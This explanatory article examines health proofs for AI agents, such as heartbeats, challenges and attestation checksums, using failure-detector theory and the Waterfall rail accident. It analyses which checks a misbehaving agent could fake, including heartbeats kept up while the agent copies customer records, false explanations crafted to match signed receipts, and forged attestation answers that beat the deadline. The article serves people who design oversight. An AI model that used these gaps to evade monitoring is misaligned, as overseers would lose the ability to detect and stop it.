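# Liveness and health proofs for AI agents, and which of them a capable agent could fake

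## What a health proof is and what counts as faking one

Some oversight schemes let an AI agent (a program in which a language model plans and takes actions with little supervision) keep running only while they receive evidence that it is working as it should. The evidence may be a message that the agent sends at regular intervals, a correct answer to a challenge, a signed record of the software on its machine, a passed test, or a reading from an instrument outside the agent's control. A *health proof* is any such evidence that an overseer requires, once or repeatedly, before treating an agent as healthy. It is evidence rather than strict proof, and how much it establishes depends on how easily an agent could supply the same evidence while misbehaving.

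### A heartbeat as a condition of authority

In April 2026 Microsoft (2026) announced a governance toolkit that plugs into existing agent frameworks, so that developers can add controls without rewriting their agents. One of its design documents, Microsoft's *ADR 0005* (2026), proposes a rule for when an agent may use the authority that someone has delegated to it:

`can_exercise_authority = identity_valid AND authority_valid AND liveness_active`

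Identity means that the agent holds the cryptographic key registered under its name. Authority means that a principal has granted it the relevant permissions, and that the grant has not expired or been withdrawn. Liveness rests on a *heartbeat*, a message sent at regular intervals whose absence counts as failure. Each heartbeat is valid for 300 seconds by default, and the agent renews it after half that time. After 300 seconds of silence the toolkit freezes the agent's authority, and after 600 it marks the agent unreachable. A frozen agent recovers when it sends its next heartbeat, but an unreachable one must also pass a check that its delegation is still valid.

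The document addresses the "ghost agent", which passed its identity check an hour ago and has since crashed, while other agents keep sending it work. The toolkit also gives agents trust scores from 0 to 1000. The designers considered deducting points for missed heartbeats but rejected the idea because an agent with a score of 900 could lose the points and still be trusted after crashing. All three conditions must therefore hold, whatever the score. *Architecture Decision Records*, Microsoft's index of such documents, lists the rule as a proposal under review.

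The heartbeat's listed contents are the agent's identifier, a timestamp and a hash (a short digital fingerprint) of its chain of delegation. None of these depends on what the agent is doing with its authority. An agent that had started copying customer records to a stranger would keep sending valid heartbeats for as long as its process ran and its delegation lasted. The heartbeat can still help an overseer find dead processes, but it isn't evidence of good conduct.

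### Liveness, health and the parties to a proof

*Liveness* means that a process is running and responding. *Health* here means that a process is doing what it is authorised and intended to do, though engineers often use the word for something in between. *Agent Health State* (Liang, 2026), an individual's draft proposal for an internet standard, notes that a ping shows only whether the server process is running. It defines a "healthy" agent as one that gives valid responses to at least 95% of requests over a measurement window. An agent could meet that threshold while leaking data. Liang warns that a compromised agent could report itself healthy, and that nobody should treat the status as proof of trustworthiness.

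*OpenAgenet* (2026), a design for connecting agents across networks, makes a similar distinction. It notes that a liveness check shows only that the process can still respond, and that even a successful trial of a critical business operation doesn't establish long-term performance or full correctness. Liveness checks are still useful for finding agents that don't respond. Liang reports monitoring data on 181,666 agents with public addresses, of which only 2,201 (1.2%) returned a valid response.

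The *prover* is the party whose state is in question, and the *verifier* is the party that judges the evidence. *RFC 9334* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues), the Internet Engineering Task Force's reference architecture for such checks, splits the prover into the environment being measured and the environment that measures it, and requires enough isolation between them that the measured environment cannot falsify its own measurements. Many health proofs for AI agents have no such split, since the agent writes its own report.

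Health measurements depend on a *root of trust*, a component that the verifier must trust without further proof. It is usually a chip holding a secret key. *PRA-TLS* (Sasaki, Ishikawa et al., 2026) uses a common one, the Trusted Platform Module, which stores fingerprints of the software a computer loaded at startup and signs them with a key designed never to leave the chip.

A *nonce* is a fresh random number that the verifier sends so that the prover cannot reuse an old answer. In Microsoft's *AgentMesh Trust and Coordination* (2025), a draft specification for the same toolkit, an agent proves its identity by signing a message that contains a 32-byte nonce within 30 seconds. The agent may also state its own trust score in the reply, but the verifier must ignore it and use the score in a central registry.

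### Four ways for evidence to fail

*Forged evidence* is evidence made without the state or key it is supposed to require. For instance, a prover might alter a software measurement or present a signature that no genuine chip produced. The usual defence is a signing key that the prover cannot reach, which is why Birkholz and colleagues stress isolating the key and how the factory installs it.

*Replayed evidence* is a valid message that someone stores and presents again after the facts it reports have changed. A nonce stops this by showing that the prover signed after the verifier asked. But Birkholz and colleagues point out that the signed values may be much older than the signature. For example, a prover running long after start-up could sign a measurement taken at start-up.

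*Relayed evidence* is genuine and fresh but describes the wrong machine. A compromised program passes the verifier's challenge to a clean computer and returns that computer's answer, which has a valid signature and the correct nonce. Sasaki and colleagues prevent this by having two protected areas of hardware encrypt the nonce with a key that both can derive only if they are on the same machine. They used Tamarin, an automated prover for security protocols, to verify that their design resists forgery, replay and relay, assuming that attackers cannot break the cryptography or modify the operating-system kernel after start-up.

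*Uninformative evidence* is a message that a misbehaving agent would be about as likely to produce as a healthy one. Better cryptography does not help, because the message is authentic. It uses the right key, contains the right nonce, and comes from the right machine.

*AgentDID* (2026) describes a scheme for agents to authenticate one another. Because an agent's condition changes while its credentials stay the same for long periods, the verifier sets the agent a small probe task and checks the result. An agent that has lost its tools or fallen back to a weaker model may well fail the task, but a capable agent that is pursuing something it should not would complete it.

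Signed explanations are harder to judge. *Verifiability-First Agents* (Gupta, 2025) describes a system that issues a signed receipt for each action an agent takes. When an action looks suspicious, the system challenges the agent to explain it, then signs and stores the explanation. The signature preserves what the agent wrote but doesn't show whether it is true. The system also compares each explanation with the receipts, so a false one has to fit the recorded actions. In an experiment with agents running on models of 7 to 13 billion parameters, removing the challenge step lengthened the average time to detect a violation by 7.1 seconds, so the explanations carried some information about those agents. A stronger model would presumably be better at writing false explanations that fit the receipts.

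Suppose an agent uses its own valid key to sign the statement "status: healthy" when it is not healthy. This is hard to classify as forgery, because the mechanism only ever required the key, so an unhealthy agent could always produce the same message. The report was therefore uninformative about the agent's health from the start, even when it was true.

### Who is under suspicion

The same evidence can be excellent for catching one kind of process and worthless for catching another, and designs often don't specify which kind they are meant to catch. Microsoft's rule is meant to catch a crashed process, which has no aims and forges nothing, so its silence reveals the crash.

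A dishonest operator poses a different problem because the operator owns the machine. Birkholz and colleagues write that in many cases the owner of a device must be unable to extract its signing keys, since an owner who had them could forge evidence at will. Their examples include the person holding a phone.

In its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), the US standards agency NIST asked developers and researchers how to secure such systems. The notice covers threats from both outside attackers and the agent itself. It lists attacks through poisoned training data or instructions hidden in material the agent reads, and models with deliberately planted backdoors. It also lists uncompromised models that still do harm because they pursue misaligned objectives or engage in specification gaming. *Specification gaming*, also called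 reward hacking, means scoring well on a measure without achieving what its designers wanted it to track. In the standard early example, from 2016, a system that OpenAI had trained on a boat-racing game learned to circle a lagoon collecting points instead of finishing the race.

Princeton's *RFC AI Agent Security*, a reply to NIST's request, argues that even this list is too narrow. Princeton's researchers found that an agent frequently produces different outcomes when it repeats the same task under identical conditions. Such an agent can be a threat without an attacker or a bad objective. A passed health test therefore describes only one run, and the next may go differently for no reason that anyone could have detected in advance.

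### The likelihood ratio

A single number captures how much a piece of evidence should move an overseer who suspects misbehaviour:

$$\frac{P(\text{evidence} \mid \text{misbehaving})}{P(\text{evidence} \mid \text{healthy})}$$

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the agent is misbehaving, divided by the probability of seeing it if the agent is healthy. By Bayes' rule, the odds of misbehaviour after seeing the evidence equal the odds before, multiplied by this ratio. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, a ratio near 0 is strong evidence of health, and a ratio above 1 is evidence of misbehaviour.

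Take an overseer who thinks that 1% of agents misbehave, and a signal that healthy agents send 99% of the time. If misbehaving agents send it 95% of the time, the ratio is 0.95/0.99, or about 0.96. The probability of misbehaviour after the signal arrives is

$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.95}{0.01 \times 0.95 + 0.99 \times 0.99} \approx 0.96\%.$$

The overseer started at 1% and has learned almost nothing. If misbehaving agents can send the signal only 5% of the time, the ratio drops to about 0.05 and the probability falls twentyfold, to about 0.05%. Healthy agents send the signal equally often in both cases, so an overseer can't determine which case applies from a record of how reliably healthy agents send it.

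By the same calculation, a missing signal raises the probability of misbehaviour to about 4.8% in the weak case and about 49% in the strong one. So even with the strong signal, about half of the silent agents are healthy and only lost a message. That is a good reason to make the first response reversible, as Microsoft's rule does.

An overseer can estimate the 99% from the logs of agents that there is good reason to trust. Nobody has comparable logs for the other figure in the ratio, because the misbehaving agents that matter most are the ones no one has caught. Designers have to argue for that figure from what an agent needs to produce the evidence (the key, the machine, the software state or the work) and whether misbehaving would deprive it of any of these. The figure depends on what kind of agent is suspected, as rough values for an ordinary signed heartbeat show.

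| Suspect | Does a valid heartbeat still arrive? | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Crashed process | No, once the last one expires | Near 0 |
| Outside attacker without the agent's key | No, unless a replayed or relayed message gets through | Near 0 |
| Outside attacker who has hijacked the running agent | Yes | Near 1 |
| Dishonest operator who holds the key | Yes | Near 1 |
| The agent itself | Yes | Near 1 |

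*Agent Status Protocol (ASP)* (Gosmar, Coin and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for agents to report their state, also concludes that a hijacked agent can send well-formed heartbeats indefinitely and that no liveness mechanism alone will reveal the hijacking. The draft puts reports from supervisors and other agents alongside the agent's own so that contradictions become visible.

### Why a thousand heartbeats are not a thousand pieces of evidence

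Repeated heartbeats add less evidence than they would if each were independent. An agent that sends one every 150 seconds sends a thousand in about 42 hours. If each were independent evidence with a ratio of 0.96, the combined ratio would be 0.96<sup>1000</sup>, or about 10<sup>-18</sup>, which would be low enough for the overseer to stop worrying.

The multiplication is wrong because the heartbeats share a cause. Suppose that a fraction *a* of misbehaving agents can keep the heartbeat going exactly as a healthy agent would, with each message arriving with probability *q*. The rest get each message through only by luck, with a smaller probability *r*. After *n* heartbeats in a row the ratio is

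$$a + (1-a)\left(\frac{r}{q}\right)^n.$$

As *n* grows, the second term shrinks towards zero and *a* stays the same. With *a* at 5%, *r* at 50% and *q* at 99%, the ratio is 0.53 after one heartbeat, 0.051 after ten and 0.050 after a thousand. Repetition therefore only weeds out agents that cannot fake the signal. If *a* is 96%, the probability of misbehaviour is 0.96% after the first heartbeat and still 0.96% after a thousand.

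*Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) shows the same effect in police line-ups. It assumes even prior odds of guilt, witnesses with realistic error rates, and a 1% chance that something about the line-up steers every witness towards the suspect. Under those assumptions, no number of unanimous witnesses brings the probability of guilt to 95%. Past a certain point, further agreement lowers it, because honest witnesses make mistakes and perfect agreement becomes more likely to result from a biased line-up. The same can happen with heartbeats. Over a connection that loses one message in a hundred, a thousand heartbeats should show about ten gaps, so an unbroken run is a reason for an overseer to look more closely.

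Pieces of evidence strengthen each other when no single trick could produce them all. *A defense of Columbo* (2010), an introduction to probabilistic reasoning in forensics, gives an example in which an observation favours one hypothesis by about 13 to 1. If the observation comes from a witness who misreports one time in six, the figure falls to about 4 to 1. The possibility of a lie limits how strong any one report can be as evidence, and it weakens the strongest reports most. Ten independent items at 10 to 1 each lose much less from a small doubt about each, and together they can still come close to the ten billion to one that a single item could only appear to provide. An overseer gets that benefit from ten checks only if being able to fake one doesn't help an agent fake the others.

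## Heartbeats and dead man's switches

Operators of large computer systems use heartbeats to find machines that have stopped. Railways use a similar mechanical device, the dead man's switch, to stop a train when its driver collapses. ARTC, which runs Australia's interstate track, defines a deadman device as one that reacts when the driver stops supplying a continuous input. Both methods treat a missing signal as a failure. Failures are harder to detect when the signal continues after the machine or driver has failed.

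### From interval to alarm

*On the Quality of Service of Failure Detectors* (Chen, Toueg and Aguilera, 2000) describes a common heartbeat algorithm. The monitored process sends a message at a fixed interval. Each time a message arrives, the monitor starts a timer. If the timer runs out before a newer message comes, the monitor *suspects* the process, meaning it treats the process as crashed until another message arrives. The system then takes some action, such as Microsoft's freeze on an agent's authority.

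A process sends a heartbeat at every interval *η*, and each heartbeat spends time *d* in transit. Its arrival restarts a timer, which raises an alarm if the timeout *T* passes before another heartbeat arrives. If the process crashes just after sending a heartbeat, the alarm comes *d* + *T* after the crash. If it crashes just before the next heartbeat is due, the alarm comes after *d* + *T* − *η*. The worst-case delay is therefore the longest possible transit time plus the timeout. Chen and colleagues call this impractical, because in many systems the longest transit time is orders of magnitude greater than the average.

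With Microsoft's interval of 150 seconds and timeout of 300, a crashed agent keeps its authority for between 150 and 300 seconds, or 225 on average, if transit time is negligible. A shorter timeout would find the crash sooner but cause more false alarms. Suppose a live process sends two heartbeats in a row, with transit times *d*<sub>1</sub> and *d*<sub>2</sub>. The timer starts at *d*<sub>1</sub> and the second heartbeat arrives at *η* + *d*<sub>2</sub>, so the monitor wrongly suspects the process whenever

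$$d_2 - d_1 > T - \eta.$$

Shortening the timeout raises the alarm sooner but reduces the time allowed for network delays by the same amount. Microsoft's defaults allow 150 seconds for delays, which is ample for a slow network. But if one heartbeat is lost, the next is due at the moment the toolkit freezes the agent, so the loss may cause a short, unnecessary freeze.

An unusually fast heartbeat makes a false alarm about the next one more likely under this inequality, because it starts the timer early. Chen and colleagues avoid this by basing each deadline on the sending schedule, so that a heartbeat must arrive within *δ* of when the process was due to send it. The longest a crash can then go undetected is *η* + *δ*, however the network behaves, and this happens when the process crashes just after sending a heartbeat. They prove that no other detector with the same heartbeat rate and limit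 on detection delay is more likely to be right about a live process at a random moment. The basic version needs the two machines' clocks to agree, but they also give a version that doesn't.

A failure detector should be judged by how often it makes mistakes as well as by how much of the time it is right. Two detectors can each be right about a live process 75% of the time even if one makes four times as many mistakes, because it corrects each of them sooner. An overseer whose alarms interrupt agents in the middle of their work would want the detector that makes fewer mistakes.

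Hazelcast's *Failure Detector Configuration*, documentation for a distributed data store, describes an adaptive detector with an adjustable threshold, φ. The chance of wrongly suspecting a failure is about 10<sup>−φ</sup>, or 0.1% at φ = 3. If this is the chance for each heartbeat, an agent that sends 576 a day will set off a false alarm about every two days, and a thousand such agents will set off nearly 600 a day. The default, φ = 10, makes false alarms very rare but slows the detection of real crashes.

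### What counts as a failure

Chandra and Toueg's *Unreliable Failure Detectors for Reliable Distributed Systems* (1996) sets out two properties for judging failure detectors. *Completeness* means that the detector eventually suspects every process that crashes. *Accuracy* limits its mistakes about processes that haven't crashed. A "perfect" detector has both in their strongest form: every working process eventually suspects every crashed one permanently, and no process is suspected before it crashes. Neither property is much use alone, since a detector could be complete by suspecting every process or accurate by suspecting none.

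No monitor can be perfect on a network with no upper limit on delays, because it cannot tell a crashed process from one that is "very slow". Chandra and Toueg therefore also define weaker versions, in which accuracy need only hold from some point onwards. They describe a practical scheme that often achieves this. When a message arrives from a suspected process, the monitor stops suspecting it and gives it a longer timeout. This works well when the network causes the delays. An overseer who suspects that the process itself is causing them should cap the timeout, because otherwise the process can keep lengthening it by sending messages late.

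In their model, a process fails only by halting early, it never recovers, and every process that doesn't halt counts as "correct". An agent that copies customer records to a stranger while its heartbeats arrive on time has not halted, so a perfect detector would be right not to suspect it. Completeness and accuracy measure only how well a detector identifies crashed processes, so a better timeout would not help it catch a running process that lies.

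### Gray failure

A heartbeat can also mislead without any deception. Huang, Guo and colleagues (2017), in *Gray Failure*, studied incidents in Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, and concluded that most of them came from components that were still running but not working properly. Their simplest example is a server with one module that handles requests and another that sends heartbeats. If the request module gets stuck while the heartbeat module keeps running, the failure detector reports the server as healthy even though no client can get a response.

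A system is in gray failure when at least one application that uses it detects that it is unhealthy while the system's own observer reports it as healthy. This disagreement, called *differential observability*, defines gray failure regardless of the cause, which might be a memory leak, a slow disk or a bad driver. If the observer instead detects trouble before any application does, the disagreement is usually welcome because it leaves time for repairs.

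One of the Azure cases shows how the disagreement arises. A bug in a network driver cut virtual machines off from the outside world. The manager responsible for them kept receiving their heartbeats, because a program on the same physical host collected them locally and forwarded them without using the broken connection. The manager took no action until a user complained.

Users can feel such a fault everywhere while the equipment nearby registers nothing. Network switches that silently drop some packets still look fine to their neighbours, so traffic keeps flowing through them. If a request fans out to *m* servers through *n* core switches, the probability that it touches one particular switch is

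$$1 - \left(\frac{n-1}{n}\right)^m.$$

With four switches and twenty servers this comes to 99.7%, so a single faulty switch can delay almost every request.

The automatic response can make matters worse. In another Azure incident, a storage server was nearly full, but a reporting bug hid this. The storage manager kept sending it data until it crashed. After each reboot the server looked healthy, so the manager sent it more. Eventually a detector picked up the repeated reboots and took the server out of service. The remaining servers then had to take more data, and some filled up and failed the same way. Restarting a crashed process is reasonable, but a missed heartbeat doesn't show that a crash was the cause.

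Huang and colleagues' main remedy is to observe a system from where people use it. Azure could send test traffic between servers to measure the delays that applications experience, read performance counters inside the virtual machines, and pool reports from many clients to find patterns that point to the faulty part. In the storage incident, the machines that used the storage began reporting errors well before the storage service detected a problem. However, no provider can measure what every application sees, and heavy probing adds load to a system that is already struggling. In a later talk, also titled *Gray Failure*, Li and Huang (2024) presented how Azure used the approach.

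Gray failure comes to light because some user is getting bad service. If an AI agent answers every request well but also does something it shouldn't, its users have nothing to complain about, so both observers wrongly conclude that it is healthy.

Protocols that tolerate arbitrary (*Byzantine*) faults do handle machines that lie. They run the same job on several machines and produce a correct result as long as fewer than a third are faulty. In 2017 Huang and colleagues knew of no production system that used them, which they attributed to cost and complexity. These protocols would also work poorly with copies of one AI model, because whatever makes one copy misbehave may well affect all of them.

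### The Waterfall accident

On 31 January 2003, a four-car passenger train left Waterfall station, south of Sydney, and accelerated at full power for more than a minute. It entered a curve with a 60 km/h limit at about 117 km/h, rolled over and hit a rock cutting. The driver and six of the 47 passengers died. The NSW Ministry of Transport's *Waterfall Railway Safety Investigation* found it highly probable that the driver, who had severe coronary artery disease, had become incapacitated soon after leaving the station. The train, a Tangara, had a dead man's device designed for this emergency, and its components worked correctly when investigators tested them after the crash.

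The driver of a Tangara train could keep the dead man's switch from triggering by keeping a handle twisted or by holding a foot pedal in a central position. Too much or too little pressure on the pedal would cut the power and apply the emergency brakes. In November 1988 an instructor at the State Rail Authority, which ran the trains, warned in a memo that "the weight of my legs will hold the deadman during motoring". The manufacturer replied in December 1990 that it could not reproduce the problem, but in March 1991 it accepted that leg weight alone could in theory hold the pedal. It calculated that the driver would have to weigh more than 115 kg, and the driver at Waterfall weighed about 118 kg.

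The Waterfall investigators found no calibration standard for the pedal. One engineering drawing specified a minimum force to engage it, but the authority had never specified a minimum force for its release. The investigators measured the pedal from the accident train and five others, and found that once a driver had engaged a pedal, roughly half the force needed to engage it would keep it engaged.

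A comparison with the weight of human legs already existed in a 1992 consultants' report, which estimated how hard a man's leg presses on a pedal by its weight alone and used the Tangara as its example. ATSB's *Collision between suburban electric passenger train 6369 and the empty express electric* (2001), from Australia's transport accident investigator, cited that report fourteen months before Waterfall. The collision involved a Melbourne driver who ran into the train ahead while probably impaired by a medical condition, and possibly asleep. The investigators saw a strong possibility that his foot had unintentionally kept a similar pedal in position.

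| Force on the pedal | Newtons |
|---|---|
| Specified minimum to engage | 73 |
| Measured, to engage | 83.8 to 95.6 |
| Measured, at release | 39.4 to 54.4 |
| Leg of a light man (5th percentile) | about 53 |
| Leg of a typical man (50th percentile) | about 71 |
| Leg of a heavy man (95th percentile) | about 93 |

Comparing the figures suggests that a typical man's leg is too light to engage the pedal by its weight alone but heavy enough to hold it down once he has pressed it. Holding is the case that matters, because drivers engage the pedal while they are well. The comparison is rough, since posture changes how much of a leg's weight reaches the pedal.

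The Waterfall investigators also tested whether the legs of an incapacitated driver could hold the pedal in position. Three police volunteers of the driver's height and weight feigned incapacitation in a Tangara simulator. With both feet well forward, they held the pedal in position by the weight of their legs alone. One foot was enough if they crossed their legs and pushed the seat back. An inert hand could sometimes keep the handle twisted too, but the investigators couldn't repeat that result reliably. Tests in the unused cab of a moving train confirmed that the simulator was realistic. The investigators concluded that the danger arose with drivers who weighed more than 110 kg. Because all the volunteers were heavy, the tests don't show whether the pedal would have worked for a lighter driver.

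The investigators also found marks consistent with deliberate circumvention of the device in the accident train's rear car and in all 29 other cars they sampled at random. Maintenance staff may have left some of the marks, but the investigators thought drivers were the more likely source. The marks don't show how many drivers circumvented the device or how often, and nothing suggested that the driver at Waterfall had ever done so. Drivers may have done it for comfort, since they had complained for years that the device caused something like repetitive strain injury. When a health proof is unpleasant to supply, even well-meaning people have a reason to get around it.

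The authority also relied on the guard, who rode at the far end of the train and had an emergency brake. Nobody had trained guards to recognise a runaway train, and this one realised something was wrong only when the train didn't brake as usual. He could have inferred little from speed alone, because healthy drivers often went too fast as well. At least 37% of trains that January had exceeded the limit on the approach to the curve.

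### Vigilance control

A *vigilance control* requires the driver to act at intervals, because an unconscious driver can supply steady pressure but cannot respond to a prompt. If the driver does not acknowledge the system within a set time, it shows a light, then sounds an alarm, and finally applies the brakes. In a task-linked system, ordinary actions such as changing the power also restart the timer, so a busy driver seldom has to acknowledge the system. Watchdogs that send a computer a question and check its answer apply a stricter version of the same idea.

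Several other types of train in the state had vigilance controls by 2003, but Tangaras did not. The train overturned about 70 seconds after the driver applied full power. Only systems that were task-linked and sensitive to speed could complete their cycle in less than 60 seconds. A study for the public inquiry concluded that the system already fitted to some intercity trains would have prevented the accident. It only needed to slow the train below about 110 km/h, the speed at which it would overturn.

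Even so, the NSW Ministry of Transport did not regard vigilance control as a completely reliable substitute or backup for a dead man's device. On another stretch of track, a train could reach a dangerous speed in less time than the shortest cycle. Any periodic check has this weakness, so its timeout has to be shorter than the time in which serious harm can happen, which may be very short for software. An agent that loses its authority after five minutes of silence may already have done what the freeze was meant to prevent.

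The ATSB raised a different concern, warning that vigilance controls might be more problematic on metropolitan lines because of the dense traffic, the short gaps between trains and the drivers' workload.

A driver can also pass the check while unfit to drive. The ATSB's *Collision between freight trains 7MP5 and 2K66, at Jumperkine, Western Australia* describes an accident in December 2019 in which fatigue had probably impaired one of the drivers. The locomotive's system showed a light after 40 seconds without any input and sounded an alarm 10 seconds later, with emergency braking to follow. The system worked as designed and the driver kept responding, but the responses became slower over the 35 minutes before the train passed a critical signal. This slowing was the best evidence of impairment available to the system, which checked only that each response beat the deadline. An overseer of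 AI agents could easily record how long each response takes and look for a trend.

The public inquiry into the Waterfall rail accident recommended that every train have at least two independent engineering defences against driver incapacitation. The state government supported this in principle, according to the national rail safety regulator's progress report, *Status of Waterfall rail accident recommendations* (ONRSR, 2018). The government replied that nearly all of its passenger trains already had two, counting dead man's devices, vigilance controls and *trainstops*, which brake a train that passes a red signal.

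At Melbourne in 2001, a trainstop slowed the train from about 77 km/h to about 33 before the collision. At Waterfall the signals ahead were clear, so a trainstop would not have acted, and a Tangara with a trainstop and a faulty pedal would have had no working defence. The investigators also listed a device to limit the train's speed among the missing defences. It would have measured speed, which is what overturned the train, and its reading would not have depended on the driver's condition.

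### What keeps the signal going

A heartbeat proves only that whatever produces it still works. In the Azure case of the faulty network driver, the heartbeat came from a virtual machine over its local link to the host, and at Waterfall the signal came from a pedal held down by the weight of a man's legs. Both signals were accurate, but what produced them could keep working after the failure that mattered.

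The first thing to establish about an agent's heartbeat is which component sends it and what else could fail while that component keeps running. Most agents are a language model inside an ordinary program that passes it instructions and carries out its actions. If a timer in that program sends the heartbeats, they will still arrive when the model is stuck in a loop, waiting for a reply that will never come, or working on the wrong task. A timer could supply everything in Microsoft's proposed heartbeat without involving the model.

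Designers can tie the heartbeat more closely to the agent's work. The program could send one only when the model finishes a step or the agent completes part of its assigned task. It could also attach a count of completed tasks, which the overseer would compare with what the agent's clients received. With each change, more of the system has to work before a heartbeat goes out. Each also brings more false alarms, because work takes irregular amounts of time and the timeout has to allow for the slowest legitimate task. If the overseer sends the heartbeat instead, and the agent stops without it, the design guards against losing the overseer but adds no information about what the agent is doing.

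In the formula for repeated heartbeats, *a* is the fraction of misbehaving agents that can keep the signal going as a healthy agent would. Tying the heartbeat more closely to the agent's work lowers *a*, and can bring it close to zero for agents that are stuck or have abandoned their task. However close the tie, *a* stays near 1 for agents that do something forbidden alongside their assigned work, because they are still doing the work that produces the heartbeat. The forbidden activity might slow that work enough for the overseer to notice, as fatigue slowed the driver at Jumperkine. A more capable agent would have more capacity to spare, so the delay would be harder to see.

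## Challenges that must be answered in time

A heartbeat is the same every time, so a simple timer can keep sending it after the rest of a system has failed. An overseer can instead send a question and set a deadline for the answer. Whoever answers must do some particular work, and the deadline limits how much else they can do first. Vehicle engineers use such questions to check that a processor still works correctly, and security researchers have tried to use them to identify the software a computer is running.

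### From pulses to questions

A *watchdog* is a separate device or program that resets or stops a system when an expected signal fails to arrive. In Compliance Magazine's *Implementing Robust Watchdog Timers for Embedded Systems* describes a simple version that treats pulses from the processor as heartbeats and resets the processor if none arrives before its timer runs out. This catches a processor that has stopped completely, for instance because electrical noise made a component miscount the pulses on a data line and left the program waiting forever. Engineers must set the timer for the longest task the program may legitimately run, so a shorter task can overrun without triggering a reset.

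Pulses that come too early can also indicate a fault. In an example from Analog Devices' *Why would a customer require a windowed watchdog part*, a processor gets stuck in a loop that sends pulses continuously. A plain watchdog misses this fault, but a *window watchdog* detects it because it accepts a pulse only between a minimum and a maximum time after the last one. Many designs also count errors and reset the processor only when too many build up.

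A program can respond on time even when its work is wrong. *Question-and-answer watchdogs* test for this, and Texas Instruments' *Q&A Watchdog Timer Configuration for DRV3205-Q1* (2016) describes one inside a chip that drives electric motors in vehicles. The processor that controls the motor requests a number from the chip, performs a fixed series of calculations on it, and returns four answers. The first three must arrive in the right order within one time window, and the last in the next window. Any mistake in value, order or timing adds one to a failure counter, and each correct set of four subtracts one. When the counter reaches a preset limit, the chip can put the motor into a safe state.

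At the slowest settings, the two windows together last 88 milliseconds and the limit is seven failures, so the chip detects a lasting fault within about 0.6 seconds. Because the chip tolerates brief errors, it may miss an intermittent fault. A processor that gets every second set right can keep the counter below the limit indefinitely.

Software can check the order of its own steps in a similar way. AUTOSAR (2024), a partnership that standardises vehicle software, describes *checkpoints*, places in the code that report to a supervising program. The supervisor checks how often the code runs, how long it takes between two checkpoints, and whether it reaches them in a permitted order. If a check fails, the supervisor can stop sending pulses to the hardware watchdog, which then resets the processor.

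The result depends on where programmers put the checkpoints. A single checkpoint at the start of a task shows only that the task started. AUTOSAR also warns that the check on the time between two checkpoints misses code that never reaches the second one, because the supervisor calculates the time only when the second report arrives.

All of these designs assume that faults are accidental. The Texas Instruments chip has only sixteen possible questions, and the company publishes all the answers in a 64-byte table. Engineers can have the processor look up the answers, or calculate them so that the check also covers its arithmetic circuits. Texas Instruments (2022) notes in the datasheet for another chip that the processor need not read the question, because it can run the same question generator itself.

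This does no harm when the fault is a broken processor, which won't look up the answers. But a correct answer to a fixed, known function shows only that something connected to the watchdog can compute the function or look it up. Harder arithmetic would not change this. An overseer who sent an AI agent a difficult sum every minute would learn only that the agent's machine could still do sums, since a short script could do them whatever the model was doing. To provide evidence about the software, a challenge needs an answer that depends on it.

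### A checksum with a deadline

*Software-based attestation* makes the answer depend on the contents of the device's memory. SWATT, published in 2004, did this for small embedded devices. A year later Seshadri, Luk and colleagues, in *Pioneer*, applied the approach to an ordinary PC. Their procedure works as follows:

1. The verifier sends a nonce and starts a clock.
2. The checking program on the PC uses the nonce to generate a pseudo-random sequence of memory locations, all within the program itself. It reads each location and mixes the contents into a running *checksum*, a number that will almost certainly come out different if even one byte has changed.
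3. The verifier, which has its own copy of the checking program, works out the right checksum and rejects any answer that is wrong or late.
4. If the answer passes, the checking program computes a fingerprint of whatever other program the verifier wants to run, returns it, and starts that program.

Random reads could miss a word of the program, but this becomes very unlikely after enough reads. For a program of *n* words, the chance that *cn* ln *n* reads miss any word is at most *n*<sup>1−*c*</sup>. With 1,000 words and *c* = 2, about 14,000 reads reduce that chance to at most one in a thousand, and Pioneer makes 2.5 million reads.

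The procedure uses no secret key, because Seshadri and colleagues assume an attacker who controls all the PC's software and could read any key that the software could. The nonce is sent unencrypted and only stops the attacker from preparing the answer in advance. Detecting altered software therefore depends on the deadline. A PC with altered software can still compute the right checksum, but it takes longer because it has to do extra work at every step to hide the change.

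In the cheapest forgery that Seshadri and colleagues identified, the extra work came to 0.6 processor cycles per step. They gave the imagined forger every other advantage, including a network with no delay, which added up to a head start of about 0.25 milliseconds. The forger's lost time has to exceed the head start, so the number of steps *n* must satisfy

$$n > \frac{c\,a}{o},$$

where *c* is now the processor's clock speed, *a* the head start and *o* the extra cycles per step. For their 2.8 GHz processor this gives about 1.2 million steps. They rounded up and then doubled the figure to allow for variation in network delay. An honest run took about 49 milliseconds, and a forged one about half a millisecond longer.

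Pioneer's designers tested the deadline for two hours at each of two locations on their network. Every forged answer came too late, but so did 5 of the 60 honest answers at one location, because the allowance for network delay was too small. The designers also used Pioneer to protect a program that looks for rootkits, a kind of malware that hides inside the operating system. The program detected every publicly known rootkit for that series of the Linux kernel.

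If the method's assumptions hold, a correct answer that arrives on time proves that the checking program ran unaltered on the expected processor, and that the program it started matched the verifier's copy. It doesn't show whether that program behaves well. The checksum will be correct even if the approved version of an agent copies customer records to a stranger.

### When the honest code is not the fastest

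The deadline works only if the honest code is the fastest way to compute the checksum. Otherwise a forger could compute it faster and use the time saved to hide the change. In a hypothetical case where the honest code takes 1.00 second, the best known forgery takes 1.13 seconds, and the verifier allows 1.05 seconds, a forger would need to save only 0.08 seconds to meet the deadline.

| | Honest answer | Limit | Forged answer | Does the forgery pass? |
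|---|---|---|---|---|
| As designed | 1.00 s | 1.05 s | 1.13 s | No |
| The forger cuts 10% from its running time | 1.00 s | 1.05 s | 1.02 s | Yes |
| The verifier makes the same saving | 0.90 s | 0.95 s | 1.02 s | No |

A cut of a little over 7% would have been enough. This failure does not involve the cryptography. The verifier receives a correct answer on time, so nothing in its records would show that the test had stopped working.

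Pioneer's margin was much smaller than the one in the example. Each honest step took about 55 cycles, so the forger's extra 0.6 cycles slowed it down by only 1.1%. After the allowance for network delay, a forger with a perfect connection needed to cut its running time by about 0.6% to pass. A longer run would have made the network delay matter less but would not have raised the 1.1% slowdown, because the honest time and the extra time both grow with the number of steps.

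Seshadri and colleagues described proving that their code was the fastest possible as an open problem. They built it from simple instructions such as addition, which are hard to speed up, and made each step depend on the last so that nobody could split the work between processors. But they arranged the instructions by trial and error, and their tests showed that the processor still had some idle capacity. They hoped that programs that search for the fastest sequence of instructions might one day supply a proof, but the ones available in 2005 could not handle a function of that size.

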